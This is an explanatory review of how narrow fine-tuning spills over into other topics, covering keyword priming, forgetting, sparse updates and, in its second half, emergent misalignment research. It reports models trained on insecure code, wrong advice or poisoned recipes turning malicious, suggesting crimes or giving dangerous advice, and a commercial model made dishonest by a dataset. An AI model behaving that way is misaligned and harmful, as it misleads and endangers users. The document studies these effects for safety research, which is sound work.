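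To test the theorem, Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on made-up data from two populations, changed the labels of a few examples from one, and measured the effect on the other. Each input was a sequence of five vectors with 80 entries each. The vectors for each population lay near a 6-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared anywhere from none to all of their directions. With 32 examples, going from no overlap to complete overlap raised the average squared change on the other population from 0.0026 to 0.156 in a linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.149 in a model with one attention layer and a small MLP. A penalty on weight movement kept the weights much closer to their old values, but the effect on the other population stayed large where the overlap was large.

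They also made the other population's inputs larger, which moved them farther from the training examples, and spillover grew. They correctly conclude that distance between inputs can't explain spillover. But in a linear model, doubling an input's length doubles the change in its output whatever the topic, so we learn little from the experiment about whether topics with different meanings are less prone to spillover.

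The theorem covers squared loss, few examples and small changes in the weights, and it assumes plain gradient descent, although the experiments used Adam. Language models train on a different loss, usually with far more text. $\gamma$ also depends only on the least affected direction. If the avocado text needs a hundred directions and tax questions don't respond to one of them, $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any spillover, even if the other 99 directions cause a lot of it. The theorem can therefore show that a change must spread, but not that it will stay on its topic. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their explanation in real language models will take more detailed experiments.

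### Vermilion sand

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this kind of spillover in language models by teaching them one short text at a time. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had the company's Gemini 1.5 Pro write a collection of 1,320 texts called Outlandish. Every text contains one of twelve keywords from four themes:

- **Colours:** mauve, vermilion, purple
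- **Places:** Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- **Jobs:** nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- **Foods:** ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ranging from facts to tall tales to randomly shuffled words. In one text, a compass needle points toward the nearest haggis.

The models were versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. While a model trained on other material in batches of eight, the researchers replaced one item with the chosen text for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They did this separately for every text. Then they gave the model openings on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of sand is", and computed a *priming score*:

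$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over openings of}\;\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{opening})}$$

A score of 1 means the text had no average effect on these openings. A similar ratio for the original text measures how well the model memorised it.

One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. It wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In some cases the new word replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence.

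We would expect this from the gradient rule. An opening about the colour of sand shares words with the end of the training text, so many of the keys should be similar, and the word whose score rises is the same. The keyword's probability also rose after openings from other themes, such as countries or jobs, but much less. So training a model to say that avocados grow underground should affect where it says mangoes and walnuts grow far more than how it explains inheritance tax.

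*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also links the spread to shared wording. After models learned unfamiliar facts through reasoning tasks, their performance fell more on tests that shared more of the tasks' wording. The drop was 25.6% on tests with a token overlap of 1.00, 16.6% at 0.89 and 5.9% at 0.52.

### Surprising text spreads further

Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of each text and found that the best predictor of its priming score was the probability the model gave the keyword in that text before training. The keyword leaked into other answers when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and leaked very little when it was higher. The pattern held for all three model families. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even when the text was in only one of every twenty batches.

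A ratio can make rare words look worse, because a word with a probability of 0.5 can at most double, while one at 0.00001 can rise many thousandfold. Comparing texts for the same keyword avoids this problem. For all 110 "vermilion" texts, the model is tested on the same openings, so the word's starting probabilities are the same and only the training text differs.

A simple explanation is that surprising text requires a bigger change. To raise a word's probability to 0.5, training has to multiply it by 5 if it starts at 0.1, but by 50,000 if it starts at 0.00001. If 30% of the change in log probability carries over to a similar sentence, the word becomes 1.6 times as likely there in the first case and about 26 times as likely in the second. Sun and colleagues checked whether memorisation and priming rose together over the first five training steps. They did in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama,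 so the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much one training step can make a model forget. With a constant learning rate, this limit is highest when the loss is high, usually at the start of training. The paper's method, FINCH, adapts the learning rate to the loss so that the limit stays the same throughout training. It reduced forgetting without lowering accuracy on the new task.

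Training PaLM 2 on a text also seems to have a different effect from putting the text in its prompt. When Sun and colleagues put each text in the prompt without changing the weights, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

### Two ways to contain the leak

If a surprising keyword causes leakage, making it less surprising should reduce the leakage. For their "stepping-stone" method, Sun and colleagues had Gemini rewrite a text so that related words lead up to the keyword. In the rewrite of a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the bananas are described as a bright red-orange before the word "vermilion" appears. For avocados, we might write that the fruit forms beneath the soil, among the roots, and so grows underground.

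They tried this on the 48 texts that had leaked most, four for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of the drop could be chance, since the worst cases in one run tend to be less extreme in the next. But in PaLM 2, ordinary rewrites and lists of the text's consequences reduced leakage less, which suggests that the stepping stones themselves matter.

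The researchers found the other remedy by accident. They were testing whether keeping only the largest weight changes from training would be enough, as other work had suggested. Keeping the largest 15% and undoing the rest preserved both what the model had learned and the leakage. So they tried undoing only the largest 8% instead. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%, memorisation stayed largely intact, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect.

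Here too, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to spillover. The version that changed 15% of the weights caused spillover, while the one that changed 92% caused hardly any. Perhaps the largest changes fall on weights that many similar contexts use, and the smaller ones are enough to identify the particular text. Sun and colleagues didn't establish why the method works.

### Losing facts or changing the subject

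After training on text about avocados, a model may do worse on general text because it has lost facts about other topics, or just because it has become more inclined to write about avocados. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, separated these two effects by training GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts.

Researchers had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 ordinary web pages, changing only the topic, the style or the facts of each. The difference between a model's losses on the two versions shows how much more likely the model is to produce one than the other. For example, if training makes a casual version of an abstract much less likely than the academic one, the model has shifted towards academic style.

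Shifts in topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on biomedical text and most of the damage on web text, while learning and forgetting facts accounted for only a small part of either. The shifts were strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a text and appeared within the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts of training. Training could produce them by adjusting a number of weights equal to only a few hundredths of a percent of the model's total, whereas learning facts required adjusting far more. A higher learning rate made the shifts larger but didn't help the model learn more facts. Mixing in some Wikipedia text reduced the shifts only modestly.

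A model trained on avocado articles may be much more likely to start an article about avocados when the prompt doesn't set a topic. A question about inheritance tax sets one, which should partly protect the answer. The shifts were weaker later in a text, but they kept growing with more training. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that topic, style and facts can't be separated perfectly, since technical terms belong to both the content and the style of a paper.

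### Full, low-rank and sparse updates

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to train their add-on matrices, freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank change to each chosen matrix. A low-rank change is a sum of a limited number of rank-one matrices. This limits how many directions the change can use, but not how much those directions overlap with the ones used for other topics.

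How much LoRA reduces forgetting compared with full fine-tuning varies. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained models on code and maths, then tested abilities they already had. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model scored 0.617 on those tests with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After similar training on maths, the scores were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. For BERT, an older model that doesn't generate text, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 19.9% forgetting with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA over a series of tasks. But final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

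Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each update to weights that other topics seldom use. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one MLP layer with a memory of a million slots, each with its own key and value. For each token, each of the layer's four heads finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and adds up their values. During fine-tuning, only the values of 500 slots change at each step. The method picks the slots with the highest score

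$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{B+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current batch reads slot $i$, and $b(i)$ is how many of $B$ = 1,000 batches of general text read it. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the reads on avocado text, but 999 of the general batches read it too. Its score is about 0.00002. Another slot accounts for only 0.1% of the reads, but just nine general batches use it. Its score is 0.0046, some 230 times as high, so training changes that one. Like whitening, the formula steers the change away from what other text has in common.

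Lin and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

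Part of that gap comes from the optimizer. The sparse version used plain gradient descent, while the other two used a form of Adam. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's score on NaturalQuestions fell by only about 36%, from 0.14 to 0.09, but LoRA also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts compared with over 0.7 under Adam. Lin and colleagues still found less forgetting with sparse updates when all methods used Adam. The choice of slots also mattered. Forgetting was worse when training changed every slot the model read, or when the method picked the most-read slots without checking whether general text used them.

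Gupta, Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), using Qwen2.5 0.5B and 60,000 medical exam questions. They added memory layers alongside the existing MLP layers and used a slightly different formula to choose slots. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

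| | Medical questions right | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Sparse memory, added | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, replacing MLP layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |

Sparse updates again caused the least forgetting, but here they improved the model's performance on medical questions less than half as much as full fine-tuning did. When training also adjusted how strongly the memory layers contributed, accuracy rose to 37.8% on medical questions but fell to 22.3% on trivia. Replacing the old MLP layers did a lot of damage, even though the later updates were just as sparse. Gupta and colleagues call the study a work in progress and note that they didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of the earlier training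 that set up the memory layers.

### Forgotten, or still there?

A falling score doesn't prove that the old knowledge is gone from the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network quickly relearned the sums it had forgotten, and language models seem to keep some of what they appear to forget.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes a way to measure the loss of facts on its own. The model trains on a mixture of isolated facts, some it already knows well and some new to it, and is tested on other facts it knows well that were not in the mixture. Since the facts have little to do with one another, a drop on the test reflects spillover. The known facts in the mixture show whether the model has learned the task's format.

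*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) tracked a model's recall of 422 old facts as it was fine-tuned on new ones. The model could recall 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning, but its recall eventually collapsed. Removing a single dominant direction from the fine-tuned model kept recall close to its earlier level, while removing a random direction had no effect. Much of the old knowledge was therefore still in the weights, and a change along one shared direction was preventing the model from recalling it.

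Removing that direction also made the model less accurate on the new facts, so the edit might simply have returned it to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with an unedited one, taken from the point in ordinary training when it first reached the same accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on new facts about real people and things, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. At 66% accuracy, the figures were 79% and 72%, so by then removing the direction no longer restored everything the model had known.

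## Why does some narrow training change behaviour on every topic?

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, "vermilion" leaked mainly into answers about the colours of other things. Training on some other datasets changes a model's answers even to questions that share neither subject nor wording with the training text. In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

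### Insecure code and bad advice

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by a reply with vulnerable code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and then tried training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

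Researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

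*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the controls that Betley and colleagues used. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the replies still contained insecure code. So the effect seems to depend on what a reply implies about whoever gives it.

In some other models, the control training also causes misalignment. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, asked Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, eight test questions. It gave no misaligned answers before training, 97 after training on insecure code and 56 after training on secure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on people's online answers to chemistry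 questions. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training of any kind, perhaps because it weakens a model's earlier safety training.

Models can also become misaligned without wrong answers to copy. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When they gave wrong answers high scores, OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model has already learned.

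The effect can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 short training steps, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

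### Old names for birds

The training data doesn't have to be harmful to have this effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained on outdated bird names and came to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that was trained only to match numbers with place names, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. Afterwards it brought up German nationalism and Germany's imperial and Nazi past without being asked.

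This has also happened in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues report that, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic traced an increase in the model's dishonesty to a dataset about business skills.

People find such effects hard to predict. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects and showed 64 of them to machine-learning researchers. The researchers correctly identified an effect in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%, so the datasets do contain clues.

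### Features for a kind of character

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after GPT-4o's training on wrong answers. They then added the direction of each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether this made the model misaligned.

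The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm. In models trained on code or health datasets with only 5% harmful or wrong answers, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the models' test answers were not yet misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

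The researchers propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. A careless or malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss when the model is trained on such advice. The same character also gives bad advice about money.

This can happen without contradicting premise 3. The patterns that represent car maintenance and making money as subjects may be nearly orthogonal, but every answer also has a manner, and a model can use the same features for that manner whatever the subject.

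*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four other models, all open-weight. Adding a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. Training on bad answers also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the weakened features realigned the models.

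An earlier paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether different datasets move a model in the same direction. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on bad medical advice and subtracted its average activations on good answers from those on bad ones. Removing the resulting direction from the residual stream cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction from a model trained on dangerous sports advice cut them from 20.2% to 4.5%. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found similar overlap in the weights, with relatively high cosine similarities between the changes that different harmful datasets cause.

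Different kinds of narrow training do not always share this direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed such directions for Olmo 3.1 32B. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. So insecure code and bad advice may cause similar behaviour through different mechanisms.

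### Why training doesn't keep the behaviour on its topic

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about cars. Soligo and colleagues showed that such narrow solutions exist by training one with an added penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The general solution, which changes behaviour on every topic, reached a lower loss than the narrow one, withstood disturbances better and had more effect on the model's predictions for the kind of text models are first trained on. They conclude that training favours the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable.

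The two-dimensional keys from the earlier example show how efficiency could favour a change that affects every topic. Let $(3, 1)$ be the key for a question about cars and $(3, -1)$ the key for any other question. Suppose we want to change one row of a matrix so that it adds 1 unit of malice to answers about cars. The shortest such change is $(0.3, 0.1)$, which has length 0.32 and adds 0.8 to every other answer. A change that adds 1 for cars and nothing elsewhere has to be $(1/6, 1/2)$, which has length 0.53. Gradient descent on car questions alone finds the shorter change, and nothing in the training data favours the longer one.

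Adjusting the usual training settings doesn't seem to stop narrow training from changing behaviour on other topics. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell while training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better on other topics.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the relationship across five models. Let $p_{in}$ be the share of unsafe answers on the training topic and $p_{out}$ the share on another topic. With $\Phi^{-1}$ converting a share to a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1), they found that

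$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{out}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{in})$$

For each pair of topics, different models and training settings mostly fell near the same line. Longer training moved a model along the line. In Qwen2.5 14B, changing the rank of LoRA updates or the penalty on large weights altered the slope $\beta$ by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered $\beta$ by a median of 0.28, so the unsafe behaviour spread less for the same amount of learning.

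In training, the model also learns something specific to the topic. In one version of the medical experiment, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* used nine rank-one add-ons to the weights. Six turned out to carry general misalignment and two were specific to medicine. With the medical pair strengthened and the six general ones reversed, only 13% of answers were misaligned, but 30% discussed medicine, although none of the questions were about medicine.

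### Closeness in superposition

Minegishi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Because features in superposition overlap, strengthening those for insecure code would also strengthen any toxic features that lie close to them. If training moves an activation vector $h$ along the insecure-code direction $d_{ins}$ by an amount $\alpha$, the reading of another feature $j$ changes by

$$\Delta f_j = d_j\cdot\Delta h \approx \alpha\;(d_j\cdot d_{ins})$$

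To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features that best distinguished insecure from secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They found each code feature's highest cosine similarity with any toxic feature, then averaged these values. They did the same for features of secure code.

| | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Cosine, secure and toxic | Cosine, insecure and toxic |
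|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 56 | 97 | 0.047 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 16 | 63 | 0.044 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0 | 6 | 0.051 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 35 | 0.045 | 0.303 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 11 | 81 | 0.076 | 0.168 |

Insecure code is closer to toxic features in every model. Within the Gemma family, a higher cosine goes with more misaligned answers. This pattern does not hold across families, since Llama has by far the highest cosine but fewer misaligned answers than three of the others. In Gemma-2 2B, wrong health, career and legal advice had cosines of 0.25 to 0.28 and produced 297 to 419 misaligned answers, compared with about 0.05 and 30 to 41 for correct advice.

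Minegishi and colleagues also filtered a training set of secure and insecure code by removing the half whose features were closest to the toxic ones. Misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B fell by 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing a random half instead reduced them only to 84.

The model seems to have learned about as much insecure code after this filtering as after random removal, since its perplexity on insecure code was 1.760 and 1.766 respectively. The filter therefore probably did more than throw out the insecure examples. The 57 misaligned answers are close to the 56 that secure code alone produced, so the filter may have removed nearly all the harm that insecure code adds. Filtering with a language model that read and judged the examples worked almost as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers.

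The derivation leaves out a step. It moves the activations directly, whereas training changes weights. If training adds $u\,k^{\top}$ to a matrix, the change in a toxic feature on some other text with the key $k'$ is

$$(d_{tox}\cdot u)\,(k\cdot k')$$

Closeness in superposition concerns the first factor, which is how much of what the change writes is toxic. The geometry of the code and toxicity features doesn't determine the second factor, which is whether the change takes effect at all when someone asks the model about its wishes instead of Python.

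Features may not even have to be close. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a single rank-one add-on that misaligned a model, although the direction it wrote had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. The two directions had much more similar effects on later activations, with a cosine of 0.42. Because the later layers are non-linear, two nearly orthogonal changes can cause the same behaviour.

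Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They have not moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes.

### Crowded together or related?

Features could be close because a model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, or because it has learned that they belong together. We can estimate how close crowding alone would bring them. Gemma-2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or 0.021. The highest of 100 such cosines is about 2.5 times that, or 0.052. The value for secure code, 0.047, is therefore what we would expect from chance, but the value for insecure code is four times as high.

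Some of that excess could come from features that appear on both lists, since a feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. About 17 shared features out of 100 would be enough. That too would mean that the model uses the same features for insecure code and toxic text, not that it lacks room for separate ones.

Crowding also predicts negative cosines, but the observed ones are positive. In the toy models of superposition, features that never occur together did the least harm when they pointed in opposite directions. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the positive cosines to co-occurrence. They suggest that people discuss insecure coding practices on informal forums where the language is often abusive. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that caused misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

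Models can make the same kind of connection without any change to their weights. In Berczi, Kim and colleagues' *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Llama 3.3 70B was given harmless biographical facts about Hitler in its prompt. After 5 to 10 facts it identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. With no weight changes to cause spillover, the model must already have connected the facts to Hitler and Hitler to other behaviour.

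The evidence therefore favours learned relatedness, so in emergent misalignment superposition describes where related features lie more than it causes the misalignment. A larger model therefore need not be safer, even though it has more room to keep unrelated features apart. Gemma-2 9B gave fewer misaligned answers than the 2B model after training on insecure code, but more after training on wrong advice in each of the three fields.

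### Where the change takes effect

A change affects every topic only if its keys also resemble keys that occur on every topic. In a chat model, the same few tokens mark the start of every reply. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that these tokens matter. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question). They tested whether the behaviour appeared under other system prompts.

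A behaviour learned under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviours learned under some unusual roles stayed limited to those roles. For each system prompt, the researchers measured how far the model's activations were from its activations with no special instructions. Behaviours spread less as this distance increased, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

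They also restored the original model's activations at selected tokens. Restoring them at the tokens that open the reply removed more of the new behaviour than restoring them at the system prompt in models where the behaviour had spread, but less in models where it had not. This fits the second factor in the formula, since keys at the start of a reply are presumably similar whatever the question.

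Misalignment still clearly varies between prompts, so "every topic" is an exaggeration. Li and colleagues gave 822 prompts to models with emergent misalignment and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model lay from the average for the training prompts. Misalignment fell with distance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they grouped similar prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

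They argue that this counts against the idea of an evil persona, because the behaviour of models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent link with distance. But the two accounts seem compatible. A persona feature can explain what the training teaches the model to write, while distance from the training prompts affects how strongly the model writes that way on a given question.

### Two avocado datasets

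Suppose one dataset contains a thousand texts in which avocados grow underground, and another contains a thousand ordinary questions about avocados with accurate but spiteful answers. None of the work above compares two such datasets, so the following is an inference from its results.

The only thing the texts in the first dataset share is the word "underground" in sentences about avocados. A direction for spite doesn't make that word more likely. Even a general tendency to state falsehoods would hardly help. If it spread the probability evenly over 1,000 false answers, "underground" would get 0.001 and the loss would still be 6.9. To lower the loss much further, training has to connect avocados to this particular word.

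The answers in the second dataset differ in almost every word and have only their spiteful tone in common. Suppose each answer's gradient has a part of size 1 along a direction for spite and a part of size 10 in a direction unique to that answer. Over 1,000 answers, the shared parts add up to 1,000, while the others partly cancel and add up to about $10\sqrt{1000}$, or 316. Training strengthens the spite direction because doing so makes every answer in the dataset more likely, and the model also uses that direction when it answers questions about tax.

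The two changes also have different effects when they spread to other topics, because few answers about tax have a place for the word "underground", while any of them can be rude. If each change raises its target's score by 8 for avocados and, as in the example with cars, by 80% of that for inheritance tax, the rise of 6.4 makes the target about 600 times as likely relative to the alternatives in an answer about tax. If "underground" had a probability of one in a million there, it now has a probability of 0.06%. If a rude opening had a probability of one in a thousand, it now has a probability of about 38%, and the rest of the answer will probably continue in the same tone.

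Training on individual facts can also change behaviour on other topics. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* includes a model trained to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, such as that Paris is the capital of Latvia. Under certain system prompts, it then gave false answers to direct questions of any kind. The trained answers concerned separate facts and had only their falseness in common. Similarly, the old bird names all come from the same century. Teaching a model to call avocados "alligator pears", an older English name, would probably change little else, but teaching it the old names of several hundred fruits might change how it talks about other subjects.

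The same source describes a case closer to the spiteful avocado answers. In the training data, about 30% of fish recipes contained an added poisonous ingredient, and all other recipes were harmless. After training, the model gave dangerous advice unrelated to recipes when the prompt mentioned the sea. The harmless recipes led the model to link the behaviour to a subject, but one broader than fish recipes.
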